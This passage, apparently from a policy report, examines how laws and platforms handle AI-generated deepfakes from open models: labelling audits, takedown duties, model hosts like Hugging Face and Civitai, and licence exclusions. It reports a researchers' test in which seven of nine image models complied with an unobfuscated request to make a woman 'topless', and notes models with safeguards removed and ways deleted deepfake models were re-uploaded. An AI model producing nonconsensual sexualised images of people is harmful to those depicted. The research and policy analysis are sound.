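Articles 34 and 35 are more useful. They require platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services, for example to elections or public health, and to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against them. One measure, listed in Article 35(1)(k), is to make deepfakes "distinguishable through prominent markings" and give users an easy way to flag them. A platform may choose other measures, but the Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend labels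 that stay attached when users reshare the content.

This provision covers realistic fakes made with any technique, including Photoshop and video game footage, whether or not the person who made them was a professional. It therefore applies equally to a picture from an open model on a hobbyist's laptop and one from a company's service. But the duty concerns a platform's measures as a whole, so a regulator could hardly prove a violation with one unlabelled picture.

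The DSA also requires platforms to apply their own terms of use diligently, and those terms can bind the hobbyists whom the AI Act exempts. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require users to label realistic AI content, although Instagram's rule leaves out still images. X offers a label but doesn't require it. According to *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platform policies, only a few platforms do more than add the label themselves when users break disclosure rules.

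The Commission can fine a very large platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. Its first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned verification badges, advertising records and researchers' access to data. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into X's use of Grok, a chatbot that users had prompted to undress people in photographs. X's parent company develops Grok, so even a fine in that case would do little to clarify a platform's responsibility for pictures made with models unconnected to it.

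Outsiders can't easily check how much AI content platforms label. Platforms have to report moderation decisions to a public database, but Rijsbosch and colleagues could not filter it for labels. Only Instagram's entries allowed a useful breakdown. About 9% of Instagram's decisions between January 2025 and September 2026 concerned synthetic media, and in nearly all of those it had removed the content or shown it to fewer people.

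### Checking uploads in China and India

China's labelling measures, in effect since 1 September 2025, require companies that generate content to put a hidden mark in the file's metadata, and require platforms to check for it. If a platform finds the mark, it has to tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no mark but the user declares that AI made the content, the platform tells viewers that it may be AI-generated. Without a mark or a declaration, the platform can label the content as suspected AI output if it detects a visible AI label or other traces of generation. The platform also records its finding in the file's metadata, where the next platform can read it.

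Unless the user declares it, a picture from an unmarked open model could get only the "suspected" label, and only if the platform noticed it. The label is sensible because it lets a platform warn viewers without claiming to know more than it does, but how much it adds depends on how good the platform's detector is.

India relies more on the uploader. It amended its rules for online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, effective 20 February, according to Bar and Bench's *Centre amends IT Rules to regulate AI-generated content* (2026). Large social networks must ask users whether realistic images, video or sound are synthetic, check the answer by technical means, and label any synthetic content. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026) adds that the rules require information about the origin of synthetic material and expand platforms'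 duties to detect some content proactively.

A platform that doesn't comply can lose its legal protection from liability for what users post, which is a much greater threat to a large social network than a modest fine. The government dropped an October 2025 proposal that labels cover at least a tenth of the picture, but kept the duty to check users' answers. Checking is easy when the file has a mark, but if a user lies about an unmarked picture, the platform needs a detector here too.

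### What happens to marked uploads

Several large platforms promised to label AI content before any of these laws required it. Indicator tested these promises in October 2025 by uploading 516 AI-generated posts to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube and checking whether they were labelled. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, while TikTok labelled only content from its own tool.

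For The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), reporters posted a video made with OpenAI's Sora that carried signed metadata marking it as AI-generated. Only YouTube labeled the video, in a description that viewers had to open, and the label read "altered or synthetic" without mentioning AI.

Two audits followed in 2026. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* used more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. In September, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, then checked for labels 24 hours after posting them.

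| Audit | Content posted | Labelled overall | Results by platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 33% | Pinterest best, at 55% |
| The Washington Post, 2025 | One video on eight platforms | 1 of 8 | YouTube only |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 items on five platforms | – | LinkedIn and Pinterest 67%, YouTube about 50%, TikTok about a third, Instagram 14% |
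| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 59 uploads on four platforms | 61% | Instagram 82%, YouTube 63%, TikTok 59%, X 41% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the auditors used different tools and platforms, but Instagram seems to have improved a great deal. In March it labelled 15 of 105 images, and in September it labelled all five files made with tools from the same three companies. Five files are too few to establish a rate, but Instagram would have been very unlikely to label all five if it were still missing six out of seven.

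Other results are harder to explain. TikTok says it reads signed metadata, but in September it labelled neither of the OpenAI files. YouTube did not label the OpenAI video that month, although IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) reports that YouTube had labelled all the OpenAI content in Indicator's March audit. Indicator found that even the device used for uploading affected the results.

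These were the easy cases, because the auditors had not tried to hide anything. To study content posted by other people, Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 public posts at the end of August 2026 and examined 500 by hand. Searches for words such as "war", "flood" and "Trump" had produced 400 of the 500, and the researchers judged 43 of those 400 to be deepfakes. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) had one of the platform's AI labels, added by either the user or the platform.

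With only 43 posts, the true labelling rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 47%. The researchers also counted only posts with clear signs of AI generation, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. The deepfakes in the whole sample had a median of 160,000 views, so the unlabelled posts were not obscure. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found visible labels on even less of the AI-generated misinformation in its sample, only 16.5%.

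Platforms appear to be adding more labels themselves. In 2025, AI Forensics' *Agentic AI Accounts*, a study of TikTok accounts that post AI content almost exclusively, estimated that TikTok was actively labelling less than 1.38% of that content. In Rijsbosch and colleagues' data from August 2026, users had added only about 40% of the labels on Instagram and TikTok. Some labels are still easy to miss, however, as 40% of those on Instagram appeared only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open.

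### Lost marks and content that never had one

Platforms remove many of the marks that other platforms need. All eight platforms in The Washington Post's test removed the signed metadata from the Sora video. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their own posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools could still detect. TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into the files, but the other platforms mostly did not. If someone saves a labelled video from Instagram and posts it on X, X may have less evidence of its origin than Instagram had.

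Platforms have a good reason to remove some metadata, because it can show where a person took a photograph. They could still keep the statement that AI generated the file, or write it back after processing, as TikTok does.

Preserving marks doesn't help with pictures that never had any. None of the four audits included pictures from an open model running on a private computer. The closest substitute is a pair of files from the AI company Luma in the September test. These files had a visible logo but no machine-readable mark, and platforms labelled two of their seven uploads, compared with 34 of 52 for the marked files. The unmarked sample is tiny, and a picture from an open model wouldn't even have the logo.

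A few platforms also try to recognise unmarked content. Pinterest uses classifiers trained to spot AI-generated images, and YouTube introduced an internal detection system in May 2026. Labels were much more common on YouTube videos uploaded from July 2026 than on earlier ones. The new system may be the cause, but uploaders could also have posted more AI videos or disclosed them more honestly.

Text largely escapes these rules. Article 35(1)(k) of the DSA mentions only images, audio and video, and India's definition of synthetic content is similar. China's measures include text, but a user who pastes a chatbot's answer into a post uploads no file and therefore no metadata. Many posts are also too short for a text watermark.

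The DSA's rules for platforms don't normally cover private messages, such as a deepfake sent to a family group, because they apply to content that users make available to the public. If the messages are end-to-end encrypted, the company running the service can't see what they contain. The recipient can report a message, but by then a false rumour or an intimate image may already have done harm.

The rules also leave out many smaller sites. The DSA's risk duties start at 45 million monthly users in the EU, and India's duty to check users' declarations applies to social networks with at least 5 million registered users. These thresholds spare small companies an expense they could not easily afford, but they also let someone whose fake is labeled on a large platform move to a smaller one.

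### Labels on genuine pictures

In 2024 photographers complained that Instagram had labeled their genuine photographs "Made with AI". They had retouched the pictures with software that recorded the use of an AI tool in the metadata. Instagram read the metadata correctly but took the use of an AI tool to mean that AI had made the picture. Meta changed the label to "AI info".

A wrong label can harm a news photographer whose work depends on being believed. Correct labels can also have unwanted effects. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite studies in which labels made people less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI pictures, and more likely to believe misleading AI content that had no label. Labelled posts can also attract less engagement, which gives users a reason not to declare that their content is AI-generated.

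YouTube lets users remove a label that its internal detection system added, but not one based on more reliable evidence. TikTok doesn't let users remove automatic labels at all. YouTube's approach protects people from a classifier's mistakes, but someone who posts a deceptive picture from an open model can also remove its label, because the classifier's result may be the only evidence that the picture is AI-generated. YouTube could require an explanation or an original file before letting a user remove the label, though reviewing these would be expensive with millions of uploads.

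### Removal without proof of AI origin

A platform can remove an intimate image without knowing whether AI made it. Under the US *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), services that mainly carry users' content must remove a nonconsensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. The person shown, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, help the platform find the image and state in good faith that its publication was not consensual. The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, tells victims they can use this procedure "whether the images are real or fake".

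Whether an image is synthetic matters more in the Act's criminal provisions, which have separate offences for authentic images and "digital forgeries". To count as a forgery, an image must look authentic to a reasonable person. The campaign group NCOSE reports in *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* (2026) that the first conviction came in April 2026, when a man pleaded guilty to publishing such images.

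The removal duty took effect on 19 May 2026. The week before, the FTC (2026) had sent reminders to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok, X and Discord. It then warned 12 companies offering "nudify" tools that they seemed to have no procedure for removal requests and could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, according to a second FTC announcement (2026). The letters were not formal findings that anyone had broken the law.

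The FTC interprets the Act broadly. Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act* (2026) reports that the guidance includes messaging services among those that may have to comply. The Act does exclude email. Victims can report only images they know about, so covering messaging services helps mainly when a recipient alerts them.

After a request, the platform must also make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies". It is unclear how much effort this requires, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The limit to identical copies is a greater problem with generated images, because the victim may have to send a new request for each slightly different version. EU courts can also order the removal of equivalent content, as in the Austrian case against Facebook, but a new picture of the same person in a different scene might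 not count as equivalent.

India gives platforms even less time. Its 2026 amendments cut the removal deadlines from between 24 and 36 hours to two or three hours. *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) notes that the change covers all content subject to those deadlines, not only AI content. The three-hour limit runs from a court or government order, and the two-hour limit for intimate images runs from a complaint.

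Short deadlines encourage platforms to remove too much. Under the American Act, a platform risks a large penalty if it leaves up an image it should have removed, but it is immune if it removes a lawful image in good faith and the circumstances suggested that the image was unlawful. The Act's removal procedure doesn't require the platform to hear from the person who posted the image and sets no penalty for false requests, so someone could use it against an artist's nude or an embarrassing news photograph. The DSA protects better against such mistakes because it requires platforms to give users reasons for a removal and a way to challenge it.

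For intimate images, some wrongful removals may be acceptable, because each hour an image stays online can add to the harm, while a two-day delay in restoring an artist's photograph is usually less serious. This reasoning doesn't extend to political pictures. If an Indian official orders a platform to remove a photograph of a protest, the platform has only three hours to check whether it is genuine, and the protest may be over by the time the platform wins an appeal.

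A small site can ignore removal requests, but authorities can seize its domain name. In June 2026 American authorities seized CFAKE.com and SOCFAKE.com, which had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes. The US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes this as the first seizure of a domain under the Act. Italian police had drawn attention to the site. American investigators shared their evidence with France under an international cybercrime treaty, and French police arrested a suspect in Nice.

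The Americans could seize the addresses because a company in Virginia runs the register of names ending in ".com". The operator of a similar site could choose an address on a register run elsewhere, and three countries are unlikely to cooperate over every small site. But the authorities did not have to identify the models that had made the images.

The following table compares what a platform has to establish under each duty, and how much harder an open model makes it.

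| Duty | What the platform must establish | Effect of an unmarked open model |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling in China | Whether AI generated the content | Only a declaration or traces of generation remain |
| Labelling in India | Whether realistic content is synthetic | The platform has to rely on the uploader or a detector |
| Labelling deepfakes as a risk measure under the DSA | Whether a realistic picture is fake, whatever technique made it | Other evidence, such as proof that an event never happened, can replace a mark |
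| Acting on reports under the DSA | Whether the content is illegal | Usually none, unless the report concerns a missing AI label |
| Removing intimate images under the Take It Down Act | Whether the image is intimate and its publication was nonconsensual | None |

In the rally example, the politician can tell the platform that the event never took place, and journalists can check. The platform can then label the post as false, or remove it if it is defamatory, without finding out which model made the picture. An invented picture of a flooded street is harder to deal with because it shows no real person who could complain. The platform might have to find out where the street is and whether it flooded, and people may have shared the picture thousands of times by then.

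## Can the sites that distribute or run open models enforce the duties?

A social network receives only the finished picture, but a model host can act earlier. It can refuse to distribute a model, and if it also runs models, it can refuse prompts and mark the pictures they produce.

### A few large sites

Most people get open models from a handful of sites. *Unmoderated by Design*, a study for AI Forensics (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), reports that Hugging Face, the largest, had more than 2.9 million models in July 2026. Civitai specialises in image and video models. Nobody seems to have published a reliable figure for Hugging Face's share of all downloads. It would be hard to calculate because download counters include automated requests and miss copies that people pass to each other.

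The best indication for image models comes from *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), which examined 15,349 variants of Stable Diffusion and Flux, two popular families of open image models. The variants on Hugging Face were downloaded about 6.7 million times a month, more than half the total downloads of those on Civitai since that site opened in 2022. The comparison is rough because the Civitai sample included only LoRA add-ons. Civitai, however, hosted about nine in ten of the variants made to imitate a real person.

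Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, call developers and hosts "critical bottlenecks" because there are few of them compared with the people who modify and use the models. The largest hosts are also established businesses that courts can find. Hugging Face has an office in Brooklyn, and its purchase by the chipmaker Nvidia (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) gives it an owner with far more to lose.

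Both sites also run models. Hugging Face has 1.5 million Spaces, small programs that users upload and anyone can try in a browser, and these usually use a model. Civitai has sold a currency called Buzz that customers spend on generating images, and people trained 446,000 LoRAs on the site in 2024. Many other companies run open models for paying customers, including the makers of apps. Bouchaud and Semenzin think that people who make fake nudes typically use such services instead of running a model at home. If so, authorities can act against much of this activity through a company, even though the models are open.

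### What people can do in a Space

On 25 June 2026, Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each. They had a language model read the source code of the Spaces that produced images or video. Only 3% showed any sign of checking the output, and none checked the prompt or the picture users uploaded.

A Space without a filter does little harm if its model refuses abusive requests, so the researchers also tested nine models behind the leading image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and asked for the same pose and face, "but topless". Seven complied, though the researchers made no attempt to trick them.

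The researchers also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They received 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, of which 73% were sexual. Among the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7%, or about 50, targeted a minor. Only 3.6% of all requests involved recognisable people, such as politicians or film stars. It is unclear how many of the others involved real people.

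Bouchaud and Semenzin treat the 73% as a lower bound for such Spaces because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. This is doubtful, since someone who got an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and people refused by mainstream services have more reason to try an unfamiliar Space. The week's requests prove that the demand exists, but they are a poor guide to how people use Spaces in general.

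Hugging Face did not answer WIRED's questions about its moderation, although some pages promoting nudification services disappeared after the magazine contacted it. In a 30 July letter to the company, published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), Senator Maggie Hassan cites reports that Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards of some image-editing tools and was working on it. According to those reports, the company considered it technically impossible to filter prompts or scan outputs across the whole site. Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could "easily filter" both prompts and outputs.

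Both sides are probably partly right. Every Space runs its author's own code, so Hugging Face has no single place to read all the prompts. But it could make a difference without covering all 1.5 million Spaces. It could require a filter in image-editing Spaces, or test the most popular ones each week with the researchers' prompt. It also maintains Gradio, the software that many Spaces use for their interface, and could add a filter there. Gradio could also handle marking by watermarking each picture before the visitor receives it.

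Under the EU's AI Act, the person who builds a Space and offers it under their own name is probably the provider and has to mark its output. That person may be a student who goes by a username and has no budget, so an authority would do better to approach Hugging Face. Sarah El Haïry, the French high commissioner for children, did roughly this in July when she referred the findings to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom, and Pharos, the police service for reporting illegal content (Loupia, 2026, *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*).

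Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, suggests that the EU's new ban on nudification systems will not cover the tools on Hugging Face because they are not apps. This seems wrong for Spaces, the site's hosted demonstrations, because a working demonstration is a system whether or not it is called an app. The argument is stronger for files that people download and run elsewhere.

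### Models made to imitate real people

Those files are harder to moderate than Spaces. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) points out that an AI system can both "contain" content and be an open-ended tool, which makes it unusually difficult for a hosting site to judge. For example, the same LoRA trained on photographs of an actress can make a harmless birthday card or a fake nude.

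Hawkins and colleagues found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai. The tag almost always meant that the model produced realistic pictures of a particular person. People had downloaded these models about 14.9 million times by the end of 2024. Of the 100 most popular, 97 imitated women. Some of the people imitated were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Making such a model took as few as 20 photographs, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and about 15 minutes.

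The download figure doesn't show how much abuse resulted. About 5,000 of the models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw" (not safe for work). Uploaders had reason to avoid explicit tags because Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people on its site. The policy did not clearly prohibit models that could make such pictures elsewhere, so an uploader could stay within the rules by choosing modest examples for the model's page.

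Hugging Face's written policy was stricter, prohibiting content published without the consent of the people represented. Hawkins and colleagues still found almost 200 models there that imitated real people, and none of their pages mentioned consent. However, they found no models on Civitai designed for realistic pictures of minors. Civitai had reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse material, and was removing another five to ten a month. A host can therefore enforce a rule about models fairly well if it looks for violations itself and the uploader hasn't disguised the model.

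Hawkins and colleagues suggest banning the most active uploaders, because a small group made many of the models. One account had uploaded 975, but that was less than 3% of the total, and half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one model. Bans would therefore have to reach well beyond the most active accounts.

### Civitai under pressure

In May 2025, Civitai banned all models made to imitate real people, after payment companies had threatened its income. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that from 23 May customers could no longer use credit cards to buy Buzz, the site's virtual currency, or start memberships. Civitai attributed the ban partly to new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Tensor.Art, a smaller competitor, soon restricted pornographic and celebrity models too,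 again because of payment companies (404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms*).

As with offshore gambling, payment companies had leverage because Civitai needed card payments, in this case for its image generator.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, according to a study by Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich. But it had announced the ban in advance, which gave uploaders a short time before the models disappeared. Hundreds of people organised on the chat service Discord to save copies, and some shared a program that moved models to Hugging Face in batches. A 404 Media reporter checked the Zurich researchers' list and found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face (*Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*).

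The copies had names like "LORA" or "Test model", so nobody could find them on Hugging Face by searching for a celebrity. Users had to look up the model's old name, old address or hash on a separate archive site, which showed what the model could draw and linked to the copy. Hugging Face's moderators could have used the same archive, or compared the hashes of uploaded files with the researchers' list. An uploader could defeat hash matching by changing a single weight, but these uploaders had not done so.

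Kamachee and colleagues report that Hugging Face left some of the models up for nearly five months despite repeated requests. When the publication Transformer asked about such models in July 2025 for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, a company spokesperson invited people to report violations. Hugging Face then removed some, but not all, of the models Transformer had identified.

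That month Civitai also blocked visitors from the United Kingdom. It blamed the Online Safety Act in a notice reproduced in a forum post headed *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository*. Civitai had concluded that it could not feasibly comply with the law's demands, which included biometric age checks, complex risk assessments and personal liability for staff. The British regulator Ofcom (2025) keeps sites that have blocked British users on a watchlist.

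The payment companies changed what Civitai offered to everyone, but British law only restricted who could visit the site. People outside Britain can still use Civitai's models to make pictures of someone in Leeds and post them where people in Leeds will see them.

### Australia's rules for model hosts

Australia imposes duties specifically on model hosts through a binding industry standard, eSafety's *Online Safety (Designated Internet Services—Class 1A and Class 1B Material)* (2024), which has been in force since December 2024. The standard applies to services "wherever" they are provided from, but only as far as they serve people in Australia.

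The standard calls a site a "model distribution platform" if it makes machine-learning models available and lets users upload them. eSafety's *Fact sheet Post consultation changes to the DIS Standard* (2024) explains that the regulator narrowed this definition after a consultation to cover only sites with user-uploaded models. A developer who publishes weights only on its own website therefore falls outside it.

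A host's terms must require account holders to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that people will use an uploaded model to make child sexual exploitation or pro-terror material. If the host learns that an account holder has broken this term, it must enforce the term, and in court it must produce evidence of what it did. If it learns that someone has used a model to make such material, it must take appropriate action, which can include limiting access to the model. What counts as appropriate depends partly on the service's scale and reach, so a hobby site has to do less than Hugging Face.

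In other respects, the standard is lenient. Pictures that people make with a downloaded model and keep elsewhere don't count as part of the host's service. A host that also lets visitors run its models is not classed as a "high impact generative AI" service, the category with the strictest duties for AI tools. Services in that category must use suitable technology to detect known child abuse material, while a host mainly has to discourage misuse and respond to any it learns of. The exception covers Hugging Face's Spaces, where the company could do most to prevent harm.

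In November 2025, eSafety announced that Hugging Face had added the required duty for uploaders to its terms of service. The regulator had warned the company that Australians were downloading models from such sites to create abuse material, including depictions of real children. If Hugging Face fails to enforce the new terms, eSafety can seek penalties of up to A$49.5 million. After a similar warning, a British company withdrew its three popular nudification services from Australia, where they had been getting about 100,000 visits a month.

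A foreign regulator thus changed the worldwide terms of the largest model host without going to court. But a term that requires "appropriate steps" does nothing unless somebody checks whether uploaders have taken them. Eight months later, Bouchaud and Semenzin found almost no safeguards in popular Spaces. This suggests that the change had little effect on how Spaces work, though it doesn't prove that Hugging Face broke its promise to eSafety, because the study mostly concerned pictures of adults, which the new term doesn't cover.

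A second Australian code, eSafety's *Schedule 6 Designated Internet Services Online Safety Code* (2025), has separate measures for model hosts on material unsuitable for children, such as pornography. Neither set of rules requires a model to mark its outputs.

### California's marking duty for hosts

California's AI Transparency Act addresses marking. The legislature passed it in 2024 and amended it in October 2025 to add duties for hosts and large platforms.

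| Who | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of generative AI systems with more than 1 million monthly users | Put a hidden mark in images, video and sound, and offer a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
| The same developers, when they license a system to others | Require licensees to keep the system able to mark, and revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that one has disabled this | 2 August 2026 |
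| Sites that offer the weights or source code of generative AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer a system that doesn't mark its output | 1 January 2027 |
| Social networks, search engines, and file-sharing and mass-messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect standard data about a file's origin, show it to users and not knowingly remove it | 1 January 2027 |

The duty for hosts could fill a gap in European law, which does not require people who publish only weights to build in marking. The Californian Act also uses the word "system", but its definition of a hosting site mentions model weights, so a host would find it hard to argue that the Act does not cover weights alone.

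A separate program usually marks a model's output, so it is unclear what it means for downloadable weights to do so. If the weights themselves have to produce the mark, hosts could offer Californians hardly any of today's image models. A more workable reading would require the developer to supply the marking program with the weights and switch it on by default. That would help with casual users and with businesses that build on the standard software, although anyone could still delete the marking step.

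The word "knowingly" also limits the duty. Hugging Face can't examine 2.9 million models by hand, and a host that never tests anything could claim not to know which ones leave out the mark. This gives hosts a reason not to test, but they can't claim ignorance about a particular model once someone sends them evidence about it. A host can test an image model without much difficulty by generating a few pictures with the developer's own software and looking for the mark.

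The licensing rule suits companies that sell access to a few known customers, but it fits open releases badly. Common open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 don't require users to keep a marking step, and they don't let the developer revoke the licence if someone removes it. A developer could write a special licence, but it would rarely discover that a stranger had disabled the mark, and revoking the licence would not stop the file from working. It is also unclear how a developer would count the monthly users of a model that people run at home.

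### App stores

People who don't want to handle model files can install an app. Apple's and Google's app stores are a convenient place to enforce the duties because reviewers can test a finished product. For example, a reviewer could generate a picture in the Lisbon start-up's app and check it for a mark within a minute. Removing an app from a store also cuts off new customers, updates and payments made through the store.

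The European Commission has started to use this route. In October 2025 it sent Apple and Google requests for information under the Digital Services Act, asking how their stores manage the risk that users, including children, will download harmful apps such as nudification tools. Both stores exceed the Act's 45-million-user threshold, so they must assess and reduce such risks. A request for information is the first step in an investigation and does not mean the company has broken the law. Australia has a separate code for app stores, and guidance from eSafety (2025) includes a requirement that stores notify the regulator when they remove certain apps.

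Authorities have also asked the stores to remove ordinary AI apps for other reasons, as data protection regulators did with DeepSeek's. A store can remove an app in one country and keep it available elsewhere, because each account belongs to a national version of the store.

App stores cover only part of the market. A website can offer the same generator in a browser, and the three nudification services that left Australia were reachable that way. Windows, Mac and Linux users can install programs from anywhere, and the most popular tools for running image models at home are desktop programs downloaded from GitHub. In *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem*, Ding and Suresh (2025) counted nearly 200 nudification programs for people without technical skills, alongside the open face-swapping models they can use. A store review that looks only at an app's description would also miss a general photo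 editor that undresses people on request.

### What removal achieves

After Civitai's ban, people looking for a model of a particular actress could no longer type her name into the best-known site and download one. They had to learn that the archive existed, find it and follow its links to a file with a meaningless name. An enthusiast could do this easily, but plenty of people would give up or never start. Kamachee and colleagues stress that many people who make fake nudes are teenagers, who may act on impulse and without technical knowledge.

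They compare this with film and music piracy. Pirated copies have always been available to people who look hard enough, but one study they cite found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. The comparison supports removal in general, but the effect may not be the same size for models. People who can't find a pirated film can buy it, but there is no lawful alternative to a model of a classmate, so someone who wants one may try harder to find it or train one from 20 photographs.

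The 5,000 models that resurfaced on Hugging Face were about a tenth of those that Civitai deleted, but this share is also hard to interpret. The reporter found only copies listed in the archive, and others may have been on private servers or file-sharing networks. People presumably saved the most popular models first, so the tenth that resurfaced could account for much more than a tenth of the use.

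Removal works best early. Once thousands of people have a LoRA, deleting the main copy mostly affects newcomers. If the host refuses it at upload, the maker has to find another way to reach an audience. It would help more if several large hosts adopted the same rule, because models can otherwise move to a site with weaker enforcement, as the Civitai models did. Even then, people could share LoRAs over BitTorrent, which needs no host, or send them in chat messages, since the files are small enough.

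Removing models from distribution sites is less useful for enforcing marking duties than for stopping the imitation of real people. Models that imitate real people are specialised, and a replacement may be worse or take effort to make. Deleting a general model that doesn't mark its outputs achieves little, because so many people already have older unmarked models on their disks. A site that runs models can do more, because it can mark everything it generates whether or not the weights contain a watermark. Users who object can download the model and run it themselves, but they lose the convenience that brought them to the service.

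### The cost to research and small developers

A rule that makes hosts responsible for what models can do would also affect lawful work. Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face had more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. Some could help criminals attack computer systems, but security researchers need models like these to test defences and to study how easily safeguards can be removed. Hugging Face took down one that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks and left many others up. Judging a model by its advertised purpose spares most research, but it also encourages uploaders to leave harmful uses out of their descriptions.

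Automatic searches would be cruder. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and Hugging Face for common code words for abusive models, including "realistic", "teen" and "petite", and got more than 26,000 results. They warn that such a word is not a clear sign of a model's purpose. A host that deleted every result would lose many harmless models, and the abusive ones would return under new names. Even a ban on imitating real people might remove models that someone wants for satire. 404 Media found two models of Vladimir Putin among the deleted ones.

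Small hosts may withdraw from a country rather than comply with its law. Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, a list of sites affected by that law, includes repo.or.cz, a public source code host that began blocking British users in July 2025. The block had no obvious benefit for British children. If small model hosts did the same, large companies that could afford lawyers and moderators would distribute a greater share of models. That would make the law easier to enforce, but would leave independent developers dependent on a few companies' policies.

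Australia reduces the problem by considering a host's size. California exempts developers with fewer than a million monthly users from marking, but its duty for hosts has no such threshold. A student who publishes a small image model without a mark would break no Californian rule, yet Hugging Face could not knowingly offer the model there. California's legislature could avoid this by limiting the hosts' duty to models whose developers have to mark them, or by letting hosts carry unmarked models for research. Either exception would leave more unmarked models in circulation, and anyone who downloaded a model offered for research could use it for other purposes.

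## Can developers and users be reached directly?

If action against platforms and hosts isn't enough, an authority can pursue the developer who published the weights or the user who made the picture. Developers are easy to identify because they usually put their names on a release, but they may have no assets in the authority's country. Users are much harder to find, although the worst things they do with a model are crimes in many countries.

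A developer can comply with a foreign law, exclude the country in its licence, or ignore the law. Complying with the EU's AI Act is fairly easy for a company that publishes only weights, because Article 50 doesn't apply to it. The Act has separate duties for general-purpose models, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) explains that free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from several of them. To qualify, a model must be free of charge, have public weights, and carry a licence that allows use for any purpose.

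Some developers don't meet even the few obligations that remain, such as publishing a summary of the training data. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) reports in *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* that only 12% of Chinese open models disclose basic training data, although 88% are accessible in the EU. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

### Excluding a country by licence

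In the first lines of its licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, an image model it released in September 2025, Tencent (2025) declares that the licence "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea". Under clause 5(c), users must not "use, reproduce, modify, distribute, or display" the model or its output in those places. A designer in Tokyo may therefore use the model but may not show the resulting image to a client in Paris.

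If the user in Brazil had made the fake rally picture with this model, posting it where people in France could see it would probably have broken the licence. It would also have broken the licence's rule that generated images must be conspicuously labelled as machine-made when published. This rule applies to hobbyists, whom the AI Act exempts from its labelling duty. But only Tencent can enforce it, the licence sends all disputes to the courts of Hong Kong, and Tencent has little to gain from suing someone over one picture.

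It is doubtful whether such terms bind everyone who later holds the file. Tencent requires people who pass the model on to include the licence, and treats using the model as accepting the terms. But if someone receives the weights on a memory stick without the licence, a court might hesitate to enforce terms that the recipient never saw. Tencent could argue that the recipient then has no permission to use the model. That argument works only if copyright or some other right protects the weights, which is unsettled because a training program, not a person, set their values. Tencent's position is weaker still for pictures made with the model, since under the licence it "claims no rights in Outputs You generate". A stranger who finds such a picture and reposts it in France probably has no obligation to Tencent.

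The exclusion may still protect Tencent from regulators. According to Freshfields, when a company outside the EU builds a product on another company's general-purpose model and sells it in the EU, the Commission generally treats the model's original developer as its provider, but treats the company that built the product as the provider if the developer has clearly excluded such use. For AI systems, the exception for unauthorised downstream use in the Commission's guidelines on Article 50 might help. But Slaughter and May point out that it isn't clear how a provider proves that a use was unauthorised, and that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems suggest that usage terms alone may not be enough.

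A developer who relies on exclusion also takes a risk. Tencent's licence bars use in 29 countries and requires companies with more than 100 million monthly users to ask for permission. Either term prevents the licence from being free and open-source in the Commission's sense. If an authority decided that the exclusion was ineffective and that the model was general-purpose, Tencent would therefore have more duties than a developer who had let Europeans use the model freely.

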